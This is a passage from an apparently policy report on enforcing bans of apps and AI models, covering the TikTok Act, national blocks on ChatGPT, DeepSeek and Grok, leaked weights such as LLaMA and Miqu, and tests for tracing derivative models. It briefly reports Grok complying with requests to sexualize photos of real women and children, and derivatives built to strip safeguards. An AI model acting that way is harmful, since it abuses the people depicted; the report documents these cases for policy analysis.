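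An app avoids the ban if its owner sells it in a "qualified divestiture". For the sale to qualify, the President must find that a foreign adversary no longer controls the app and that the US business has no "operational relationship" with its former Chinese affiliates. The Act specifically rules out data-sharing agreements and cooperation on the recommendation algorithm, which chooses the videos each user sees. A company counts as foreign-controlled if Chinese owners together hold at least 20% of it, or if it is subject to their direction. The 20% threshold has a precedent in the Radio Act of 1927, which denied licenses to companies if foreigners owned a fifth of their stock.

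ByteDance had 270 days to sell TikTok, until January 19, 2025. The President could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, after certifying to Congress that a sale was well advanced and that binding agreements were in place. A sale after the deadline would still lift the ban.

### A penalty for each user

Placing the duty on app stores and hosting companies instead of users made the law easier to enforce. TikTok had about 170 million users in the United States, far too many to pursue, but it depended on a few large companies with offices and assets in the country. Punishing people for watching videos would also have been much harder to defend in court.

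Those companies face a maximum penalty of $5,000 for each US user who accessed, maintained or updated the app because of the violation. Someone who updates the app ten times counts once. If an app store kept offering TikTok after the deadline and two million Americans downloaded or updated it there, the maximum would be $10 billion. For a hosting company whose servers supported the service for all 170 million users, it would be $850 billion. A court could set a lower figure, but no app store or cloud provider earns enough from TikTok to accept such a risk.

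The Act covers only hosting and distribution within US borders, so it does not appear to stop a foreign company from serving Americans from abroad. It also doesn't require anyone to delete the app from phones, though installed copies would probably work less and less well without updates and nearby servers.

### The free-speech challenge

TikTok and a group of its users argued that the Act violated the First Amendment. The government did not dispute that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible, so the law amounted to a ban. The ban would deprive users of a place to speak and TikTok of the ability to choose what to show them.

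The outcome depended largely on how strictly the courts reviewed the law. A law that targets speech for its content normally faces strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. A law that burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a burden on speech that is not substantially greater than necessary.

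The government justified the Act by arguing that China could obtain Americans' personal data through ByteDance and could secretly change what TikTok recommended. The second concern is much closer to the content of speech. The D.C. Circuit assumed that strict scrutiny applied and accepted both justifications, even though the government acknowledged having no specific intelligence that China had manipulated TikTok's content in the United States.

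The Supreme Court relied only on the concern about data collection. It found that this concern had nothing to do with anyone's message, applied intermediate scrutiny, and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for this reason alone. If a user shares a contact list, for example, TikTok can collect the names, photos and job titles of people who never joined. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to demand such data because it had better ways to spy. The justices deferred to Congress's prediction of the risk because Chinese law lets the government demand data from companies and China had spent years collecting data on Americans.

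All nine justices agreed on the result, but Neil Gorsuch doubted that the law was content-neutral. He was glad that the Court had not endorsed the argument about secret manipulation, writing that one man's "covert content manipulation" is another's "editorial discretion". He was also glad that it had refused to consider classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see. The D.C. Circuit had also decided the case on the public record. Anthropic's customers had no comparable public record to examine when they lost access to Fable.

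TikTok also argued that the Act left out other apps that collected just as much data. The Court answered that Congress may address one part of a problem at a time, and that TikTok's size and Chinese ownership justified treating it differently. But it stressed "the inherent narrowness" of its decision and said that a law against any other speaker would need a separate analysis. Banning an AI model for the answers it gives would be harder to defend on these grounds, since the government's reason would concern content.

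### Punishing a company by name

The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish a particular person or group without a trial. In a brief, the law professor Steilen (2024) drew on the colonies' experience with such laws to argue that the TikTok Act was one, because it had a specific target and its consequences had historically been regarded as punishment. TikTok compared the Act to a confiscation of property and to laws that barred people from a profession.

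The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Act singled out TikTok, so the dispute was about punishment. It did not decide whether the protection covers companies at all, and applied three tests on the assumption that it does:

- **History.** The court compared the Act to ordinary rules that keep companies out of certain lines of business. TikTok could sell and return to the US market at any time, whereas the traditional punishments offered no such exit.
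- **Function.** A burden counts as punishment if it is so disproportionate that the stated purpose is not believable. The court found that removing Chinese control was a conventional response to a security risk.
- **Motive.** TikTok needed unmistakable evidence that Congress meant to punish it, and the court said it had not come close.

TikTok's equal-protection claim failed for similar reasons. The judges noted that the company had received more process than a company under the general route would get, including long negotiations and individual attention from Congress. They also rejected the claim that the government was taking property without compensation, because TikTok still had users, a brand and computer code to sell, even if China refused to allow the sale of the algorithm.

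This reasoning is weakest on the sale. TikTok (2024) wrote in its petition that "in reality, there is no choice", and the government had conceded that a sale was not feasible in time. The court answered that China's export restrictions, not the Act, were to blame. That is a fair account of who is responsible, but it does not make a sale any easier for the company.

The Supreme Court considered only the free-speech question, so the D.C. Circuit's decision remains the main ruling on attainder. That ruling is less useful for defending a law that bans an AI model for what it can do. Selling TikTok would end Chinese control of it, but a model that can design a weapon could still do so under a new owner. To give the developer a similar way out of the ban, a legislature would have to let it return to the market once it had fixed the danger.

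### The shutdown and five orders not to enforce

TikTok switched off its US service on the night of January 18, 2025, shortly before the ban took effect. Trump, who would take office on January 20, promised that companies helping to keep the app running would face no liability. TikTok returned within a day. Many users had not yet noticed it was gone, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025).

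On his first day in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the Act for 75 days. He renewed the pause four times. The White House's *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (2025) sets out the full sequence.

| Date of order | Enforcement paused until |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | April 5, 2025 |
| April 4, 2025 | June 19, 2025 |
| June 19, 2025 | September 17, 2025 |
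| September 16, 2025 | December 16, 2025 |
| September 25, 2025 | January 23, 2026 |

These orders did not use the extension in the Act, though news reports often called them extensions. The Act's extension would have required Trump to certify progress toward a sale, and it could not have lasted beyond April 19, 2025. In his orders, Trump acknowledged that the ban was in effect and told the Justice Department to ignore violations. In the first, the White House's *Application of Protecting Americans From Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act to TikTok* (2025), he said he needed time to review the intelligence and avoid an abrupt shutdown. He also claimed that neither states nor private parties could enforce the Act in the department's place.

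Apple and Google wanted more than a presidential order, so they kept TikTok out of their US app stores for almost four weeks. People who already had the app could still use it. On February 11, Attorney General Pam Bondi (2025) wrote to both companies, in *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, that the Justice Department was "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" over their conduct from January 19 to April 5. The app returned to both stores two days later.

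According to Lawfare, at least ten companies, including cloud providers, a television maker and a phone network, received letters promising that they faced no liability. Without that promise, a later administration could have demanded penalties for violations during the pause. Attorney General Bondi based the waiver on her authority over federal lawsuits and settlements. No court has decided whether that authority lets her forgive violations in advance, as her letters did for the weeks until April 5.

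Prosecutors routinely decline to bring cases, often because they have limited time and money. Trump and Bondi went further by telling companies in advance that they could do what the Act forbids. Bondi justified this by saying the ban would interfere with the President's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, as the ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban* reports. But Congress had already weighed national security when it passed the law, and the Supreme Court had upheld that judgment three days before Trump's first order. The Act also says the Attorney General "shall" investigate possible violations. The Justice Department took no public step to do so, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026).

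The Act was easy both to enforce and to suspend because a few companies controlled access to TikTok and only the Attorney General could penalize them. A handful of letters to these companies was enough to keep the app available. The companies had taken the penalty seriously, shutting down and removing the app, but after the letters their legal risk depended more on the administration's promises than on the text of the statute.

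### RedNote and virtual private networks

In the week before the deadline, many American TikTok users joined RedNote, a Chinese social app known in China as Xiaohongshu. It topped Apple's US chart of free apps. The Act did not name RedNote, which has no connection to ByteDance, so app stores could keep offering it.

The President could have tried to designate RedNote, but the process would have been slow. If he had published the notice and sent Congress the required report on January 20, 2025, the earliest he could have made the designation was February 19. The 270-day waiting period would then have run until November 16. Biden had set up a committee to handle designations, and its deadline for writing procedures was January 20, the day after the TikTok ban began.

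The law was meant to keep Americans' data from China, but the new users were giving theirs to another company subject to Chinese law. Gorsuch had warned that a determined adversary might "replace one lost surveillance application with another". Here the users made the switch themselves, some of them in protest against the ban.

Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) also jumped around the shutdown. A VPN disguises a user's location but doesn't change the country of their app store account, so downloading TikTok could also require a foreign account. The searches show interest in evading the ban but don't show how many people succeeded. The interruption was too short to show how many users would have settled on RedNote, kept using a workaround or moved to an American app such as Instagram.

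### The ownership deal

On January 22, 2026, a day before the last pause ended, TikTok completed a deal to move its US app into a new joint venture. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX each took 15%, and ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to *TikTok finalizes deal to keep operating in US* (Schulze, 2026). Oracle was one of the companies that had received a no-liability letter.

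Trump had determined the previous September that the planned deal met the Act's conditions. His order said the venture would control the algorithm, retrain it under the supervision of American security partners, and store US data in an American company's cloud. ByteDance's stake is just under the 20% limit. The Act counts all Chinese holdings together, including indirect ones, so another 0.1% in Chinese hands would breach the limit.

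It is harder to tell whether the two businesses are really separate. Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Completes Spinoff to Operate in US* (2026) reports that ByteDance transferred only parts of TikTok's US business and that TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the new company's board. A board seat does not prove that ByteDance controls the venture, but the Act forbids any operational relationship. The President decides whether one exists, and in this case he had also approved the deal. OPB reports that some of the investors had raised money for Trump's campaign or invested in his family's businesses.

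The Act helped change who owns TikTok. ByteDance had resisted a sale since 2020 and gave up most of the US venture only after Congress passed the ban and the Supreme Court upheld it. But the change came a year after the Act's deadline, on terms that no court had reviewed.

On March 5, 2026, two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors Alphabet and Meta asked the D.C. Circuit to review the deal. They argue that it "facially violated" the Act, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*. In April they sought to add allegations from a former TikTok employee (*Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* listed the case as ongoing in mid-2026.

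The administration has treated the security problem as solved. In August 2026 it ended a separate ban on TikTok on federal devices, citing the app's new ownership (PYMNTS, *White House Undoes TikTok Ban on Government Devices, Citing New Ownership*, 2026). The 2024 Act was still in force that month, so its ban could apply to TikTok again if a court found that the deal did not meet the Act's conditions.

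## National blocks on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Most of the governments that have blocked AI chatbots since 2023 wanted to change how a service worked, whereas Congress wanted the TikTok law to change who owned the app. These governments acted under existing laws on personal data or obscene material, and most of the blocks ended within weeks.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, the president of the Garante, Italy's data-protection authority, signed an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. A chatbot has to process what its users type, so the order amounted to a ban on ChatGPT. Under Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which the order used as its legal basis, regulators can limit or ban the processing of personal data.

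The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), a later decision that recounts the case, adds that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

Only OpenAI had to act, and it blocked users in Italy itself without involving internet providers, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On April 11 the Garante listed its requirements and promised to suspend the order if OpenAI met them by April 30, according to its *ChatGPT* notice. Italians regained access on April 28, after OpenAI had published a fuller privacy notice, added a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and introduced an age check. OpenAI did not retrain the model, so the data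 that the Garante had objected to still shaped ChatGPT's answers.

### Programmers during the block

The sudden order let economists measure what happens when a country loses access to a chatbot. They can test whether activity changed more in Italy than elsewhere, a method called difference-in-differences. This is better than comparing activity levels directly, because programmers in different countries work at different rates anyway. *Beyond Code* (2025), which covers 16 weeks around the block, reports 5.33 saved code changes a week for the average Italian developer on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and 4.73 in France and Portugal.

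In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared GitHub users in Italy with users in Austria and France, about 8,200 in all, on the Monday and Tuesday before Italy blocked ChatGPT and the Monday and Tuesday after. Their main measure was whether a user published a finished version of a program for others to install. Among users in Italy who listed an employer or other organization, the chance of publishing on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a norm of 2.4%. The difference disappeared over the next three working days.

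The abstract calls this a 50% fall in output, which is broader than the result. Total activity on GitHub did not fall, and two wider measures of output showed no statistically significant change. Users without a listed organization showed no effect on any measure. The estimate is also imprecise, because few people publish a finished program on any given day. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 10% to a fall of roughly 90%.

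The two economists suspected that programmers had spent those days finding a way around the block. To check, they compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. Italian searches about virtual private networks (VPNs) rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale of relative interest on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. They also looked at Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder for a website to recognize and refuse, rose by about 9%, while use of the ordinary ones barely changed.

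A year later the same economists replaced the paper with a larger one and reached a different conclusion. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) added Spain and followed more than 36,000 users for four working days before the block and four after. They found no significant overall change in how likely users were to do any productive work on a given day. Users with accounts opened in 2017 or later became about 8% more likely to record some output, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes these users proposed. Users with older accounts closed fewer reported problems, a fairly routine task.

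ChatGPT may have given beginners faulty code that they could not recognize as faulty, or it may have distracted them. Kreitmeir and Raschky cannot tell which, because they don't know who had used it. The finding on accepted changes remains statistically significant after a correction for testing many outcomes, but the rise in their main measure of output does not.

Neither paper shows how many people regained access to ChatGPT. Someone who searches for a VPN may never install one, and people use Tor for many purposes. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard stayed available, so the results concern the loss of one product among several. The results on output also cover only public code in the days before Easter, so they reveal little about private company work or a block that lasts for months. There is fairly strong evidence that Italians immediately looked for a way around the block, but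 the evidence on output is weak because its direction changed with the sample and the measure.

### The annulled fine

The Garante continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, finding that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed people, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. The Garante also ordered a media campaign about how OpenAI trains its models.

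In March 2025 the Court of Rome suspended the decision that followed the Garante's full investigation, and a year later it annulled both the decision and the campaign, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) and Wilson Sonsini's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026). The court found that Italy had no jurisdiction, but it did not clear OpenAI of the violations, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the block began, but it had opened one in Ireland by the time of the fine. The Garante's earlier emergency order had led to changes in ChatGPT within a month.

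### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

In January 2025, the chatbot from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. The company offered it through an app and a website, and also published its models' weights. Regulators in all three countries objected to how DeepSeek handled users' data.

The Garante questioned DeepSeek on January 28. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. The regulator found that people in Italy could still use the website. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing their data at once. The violations the regulator found included storing the data in China without the required safeguards, publishing the privacy policy only in English and having no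 representative in the EU.

This order set no deadline and did not list any fixes. DeepSeek only partly complied, since its website and installed copies of its app kept working, according to Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025) lists the measure as still in force. Yet in April 2026 Italy's competition authority accepted binding commitments from DeepSeek to warn Italian users more clearly that the chatbot can make things up, according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* (2026). The authority would have had little reason to negotiate those warnings if the Garante had kept the service out of Italy.

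South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took a softer approach. It recommended that DeepSeek suspend its app while officials reviewed it, and DeepSeek agreed, according to Fortune's *China’s DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea’s app stores* (2025). New downloads stopped on February 15, but the web service stayed open, according to The Edge Malaysia's *New downloads of DeepSeek suspended in South Korea, data protection agency says* (2025). Officials could only advise existing users not to enter personal information.

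The commission reported in April that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without consent, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). One of these companies, an affiliate of ByteDance, had also received the text of users' prompts. The commission estimated that about 1.5 million people were affected. That figure is 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days, so it probably counts regular users many times.

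DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to the ByteDance affiliate on April 10. It also added an age check and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*, downloads resumed on April 28 after a pause of about ten weeks, once the company had published a Korean privacy policy and accepted part of the commission's recommendations.

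Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to withdraw its app or make its data transfers lawful. The company did neither. According to Matussek, in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*, Kamp did not impose a fine, because Germany could not have enforced it in China. Instead, on June 27, she reported the app to Apple and Google under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025).

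A platform has to review such a notice, but it may disagree. Google and Apple both refused to block the app, and Kamp's office planned an internal complaint to each company, with out-of-court dispute settlement as a possible next step, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection's *Jahresbericht 2025*. The same two companies had kept TikTok out of their US stores for weeks, but in that case they faced heavy penalties. In *From Transfers to Takedowns*, the Cross-Border Data Forum objects that such notices make app stores judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could be illegal in one EU country and legal in another. Still, Kamp faced a real difficulty, because the company she had found in violation had no office in the EU, and the firms within her reach did not have to accept her finding.

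### What remains after an app is gone

If Apple removes DeepSeek's app from its store, new users cannot install it, but they can still reach the same model through a browser. To cut off access to the website too, a government would have to order internet providers to block it, and users could still get around the block with a VPN.

DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so a hospital in Milan could run a model on its own computers without sending prompts to China. The Garante's complaint about storage in China would then no longer apply. During the suspension in South Korea, the chair of the privacy commission told reporters that companies' use of open-source models was "something to be encouraged", provided that officials watched for security problems, Asia Business Daily reported.

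Objections to the training data are harder to avoid because they concern the model itself. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection points out that it may be impossible to remove a person's data from a trained model without deleting or retraining it, and that removing the data after publication would mean deleting every copy of the model. None of the regulators attempted this with DeepSeek.

### Grok and sexualized images

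Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can edit photographs. Around the start of 2026, users of Musk's social network X publicly asked it to undress women in photos or put them in bikinis. Grok often complied, in some cases with pictures of children.

Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on January 10 under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. Malaysia's communications regulator blocked it a day later, citing the country's communications law. The regulator had already sent notices to X and xAI, but considered their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful images. The Philippines also blocked Grok for several days that month.

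These governments objected to one function but blocked the whole chatbot. They acted through internet providers, which can see what site a customer connects to. Because the connection is encrypted, providers can't see whether the customer is asking for a translation or a fake nude. Only xAI could switch off that function and leave the rest running. The blocks also left X online, where Grok has an account that replies to users.

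X had at first limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. On January 14 it announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people on X to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. Malaysia restored access on January 23, after the company confirmed its new safeguards. After X described its measures in a letter, Indonesia restored access on February 1 but warned that it could block Grok again. The blocks probably added to the pressure on X, but authorities in Britain and California opened investigations in the same week, so it is hard to say how much the blocks achieved alone. The EU later banned "nudification" apps as a category.

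### How the blocks ended

| Measure | Who had to act | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT | OpenAI | Four weeks | Privacy notice, objection form, age check |
| Italy, DeepSeek | DeepSeek | No recorded end | Nothing so far |
| South Korea, DeepSeek | DeepSeek | Ten weeks | Changes to data handling, Korean privacy policy |
| Berlin, DeepSeek | Apple and Google | Never took effect | Both companies refused |
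| Malaysia, Grok | Internet providers | 12 days | New limits on image editing |
| Indonesia, Grok | Internet providers | Three weeks | Written commitments from X |

In the four cases where access returned, the government wanted the service to change and the company wanted to keep its users. Each regulator could name a fix that the company could make within weeks. Italy's DeepSeek order and the Berlin notice came closer to demanding removal, although Kamp would also have accepted lawful data transfers. DeepSeek remained available in both Italy and Germany.

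DeepSeek's responses in South Korea and Italy show the contrast most clearly, because the product and the complaints were much the same. The Korean commission offered DeepSeek a way to return to the market, and the company changed its service. In Italy, the Garante ordered an indefinite stop two days after its first questions, and DeepSeek denied being in the Italian market. The Korean offer may have made the difference, or DeepSeek may have cared more about South Korea. Either way, a regulator had leverage only over a company that wanted to stay, and a government that wants to ban a model permanently cannot offer its developer a way to return.

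## Model weights that leaked: LLaMA and Miqu

Italy and South Korea could bargain with OpenAI and DeepSeek because each company ran a service that it could change. Once a model's weights leak, nobody controls all the copies. The two best-known models to leak were LLaMA in 2023 and Miqu in 2024. No government had banned either one, but their developers had restricted who could have them, and those restrictions failed as soon as one copy got out.

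### LLaMA

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Researchers could apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case, according to CyberScoop. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. The files spread by torrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another without a central server. One person proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model.

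Meta sent takedown requests that month. Hugging Face removed copies of the weights, and GitHub removed a script that downloaded them from elsewhere. So many laboratories publish through Hugging Face that *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) calls the site a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. But a torrent has no host to notify. Meta's request to GitHub also relied on copyright, which may not protect weights because they are produced by a training program rather than written by a person. A government ban would not depend on copyright, but it would be just as hard to enforce against torrents.

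Derivative models appeared within weeks. Stanford researchers trained the smallest LLaMA model on about 52,000 instructions and answers generated with an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The resulting chatbot, Alpaca, combined inheritance of LLaMA's weights with distillation from the OpenAI model. The researchers soon took down their public demonstration because of its false answers and running costs. By then they had published their data and code, so anyone who had LLaMA could repeat the work.

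In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led a subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They argued that Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, whether it had considered hosted access instead, and whether it had sent takedown notices. To show the danger, they reported that LLaMA had written a note posing as someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT had refused to write.

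The senators' examples of actual misuse were mild. They included people automating their conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca, a model made by the kind of researchers Meta had meant to reach. The senators also accepted that open models let more people find and fix weaknesses. They worried mainly about future misuse that Meta could not stop.

Six weeks after the letter, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for research and most commercial uses. The original LLaMA had stayed within Meta's chosen group for about a week before it leaked, and within five months Meta had stopped trying to restrict such models to that group. It is hard to say whether the leak influenced that decision. According to the senators, Meta's chief AI scientist had already described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

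### Miqu

Around January 28, 2024, a Hugging Face user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named Miqu-1-70B, as Gao (2024) recounts in *Where does Miqu come from?* An anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. Users noticed that the model had the same prompt format as models from the French developer Mistral. In early tests by users, it mostly equaled or beat Mistral's strongest open-weight model, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder.

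Some users suspected that Mistral had secretly released Miqu. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then explained on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model, as VentureBeat reported. Mistral had built that model from Llama 2, so a ban on Llama 2 and its derivatives would have covered the renamed copy, Miqu.

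The users had guessed correctly, but their clues didn't prove it, since any developer can adopt Mistral's prompt format and a model trained on Mistral's answers might resemble the original. The public could be sure only because Mensch confirmed it. A developer facing penalties under a ban would have less reason to confirm a leak.

A watermark can help a company identify which customer leaked a copy, but it does not stop anyone from using that copy. Mistral does not seem to have wanted to stop people from using Miqu. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader might credit the company. Users there argued about whether to report the model, and one wrote in the thread *Ethical issue(s)* that Mistral "seems to not care". A copyright takedown depends on the owner wanting the files removed, so a government that wanted Miqu taken down would have had to require Hugging Face directly to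 remove it.

### Breaches and claimed leaks in 2026

Two of the most publicized AI leaks of 2026 involved source code and access to a hosted model rather than weights. In March, Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, as Fortune (2026) reported. The company sent GitHub a takedown request, according to Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026). In April, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies. Fortune (2026) quotes a security executive who considered such a leak nearly inevitable, since thousands of people at those companies probably had access. Because the model was hosted, Anthropic could still cut the outsiders off once it found them.

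In October 2026, intruders twice broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. The company said they reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, reports that these included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. Investigators blamed the first breach on a financially motivated criminal group, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

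An unfinished model may be worth little, and nothing suggests that these weights have circulated as LLaMA's did. But the breaches matter for a ban because they happened at an intermediary. A developer can protect its own servers well and still lose its weights through a firm it pays to train or run the model.

At least one claimed leak has come without proof. In *numbat* (2026), an anonymous user, burner22, announced on Hugging Face what they said was an unfinished version of Anthropic's next large model, with about 14 trillion weights. The page listed only the first of 772 weight files, so users could not run the model and test its behavior as they had tested Miqu's. The uploader's two main arguments were that the codename "numbat" had appeared in the Claude Code leak and that the files were consistent with one another. But the codename had been public since March, and anyone with enough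 skill can generate consistent files.

### Identifying a forbidden model

Hosts would have to check a great many models. Hugging Face had over 300,000 model repositories in August 2023 and 555,755 in March 2024, according to *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024), and by July 2026 it had 2.9 million. Many of these are derivatives of popular models. Meta counted more than 60,000 derivatives of its Llama models on the site in 2024. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among nearly two million models and found that derivatives often carry looser licenses than the original models' terms allow. A warning or restriction attached to the original can therefore disappear after a generation or two.

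Some people make derivatives to remove safeguards. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026.

The simplest way to find a forbidden model is by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's exact contents. Identical files have the same hash, but changing one weight produces a completely different one. A host with LLaMA's hash on its list could automatically block exact copies. It could not have detected the compressed Miqu using the hash of Mistral's original.

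Comparing weights can still work after such changes, because a compressed or lightly retrained model has weights close to its parent's. But the examiner needs both sets of weights. Mistral had never published its original, and a company that offers a suspect model only through hosted access does not have to show its weights to anyone. In the numbat case, only Anthropic could make the comparison.

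A third method, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025), compares models' answers and needs no access to weights or training data. Further training usually changes a model only a little, so its answers stay closer to its parent's than to those of unrelated models.

The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and several unrelated "control" models. Prompts with an obvious continuation are useless, because nearly every model would complete them the same way. The tester looks only at the first token of each answer, and the similarity of two models is the share of prompts on which their first tokens match.

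No fixed level of similarity proves descent, since unrelated models also agree often. Suppose a suspect matches Heron, the invented model from the opening section, on 1,500 of 3,000 prompts, and matches the closest control on 1,200. The gap is ten percentage points, almost eight times the standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 prompts, the same gap would be about one standard error, which is almost no evidence. The tester makes this comparison with every control, applies a stricter standard to allow for the number of comparisons, and names a parent only if it is significantly more similar to the suspect than every other candidate.

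Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. With 3,000 prompts per model, the test reached a precision of 90–95%, so at least nine in ten of the family links it reported were real. Its recall was 80–90%, so it missed 10–20% of derivatives. Precision was close to 100% when the examiner already suspected a particular parent. The researchers got similar results with only 500 prompts by choosing more revealing ones.

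Precision depends heavily on the choice of control models. With only four, picked at random, it fell to 55% on one set of models and below 10% on the other, which contained more specialized models. Two medical models can agree because both learned medicine, and a tester who compares them only with general chatbots may mistake this agreement for a sign that the models are related.

These results come from models with at most four billion weights, while Miqu had 70 billion. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to fool the test. They acknowledge that a developer could alter a model's outputs to hide its parent.

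Precision would also be much lower in a search of a whole site. In one of the two test sets, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. Suppose instead that a host checks a million models, of which 1,000 descend from a banned one. A test with 85% recall would find 850 of them. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other 999,000, it would produce 9,990 false matches, and fewer than one in twelve flagged models would descend from the banned one. A match is a good reason to ask an uploader for training records, but a poor basis for an automatic penalty.

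*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single parent. It repeatedly picks out models that are unusually similar to the suspect model until none remain. The set is designed to contain all the true ancestors at a confidence level chosen in advance. This suits merged models, but an examiner still has to know which candidates to test.

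Any test that compares models' answers also requires querying the banned model, which is easy if its weights are public. But after a shutdown like that of Fable and Mythos, outside examiners could do this only if the developer or the government kept a copy running for them.

### Preventing theft before prohibiting release

Tests and takedowns do little to undo a leak, so a ban on releasing a closed model depends on how well its developer guards the weights. The weights remain on the developer's servers under a ban, and a thief can copy them without altering the original, so the developer may not notice the theft, as SecurityWeek points out. A government could then ban the release of a model that a rival is already running.

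The usual scale for measuring this protection comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) covers amateurs. SL2 adds professional criminals looking for easy targets, and SL3 adds organized cybercrime groups and insiders. SL4 adds routine operations by leading state hackers. SL5 is meant to stop even the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority.

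Neither leak required an attacker of that kind. An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked Miqu, and LLaMA leaked after Meta had sent the weights to outside researchers. Better security on either developer's servers would not have helped, because the copies were already elsewhere. Giving partners hosted access instead of the weights would have addressed the problem more directly.

It is hard to tell which security level today's developers have reached because, according to the talk *Security*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, companies do not state their levels publicly. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which lists 43 security controls and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. That target would make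 little sense if developers already met it, so a government that bans a model's release today should assume that a determined state could still steal the weights.

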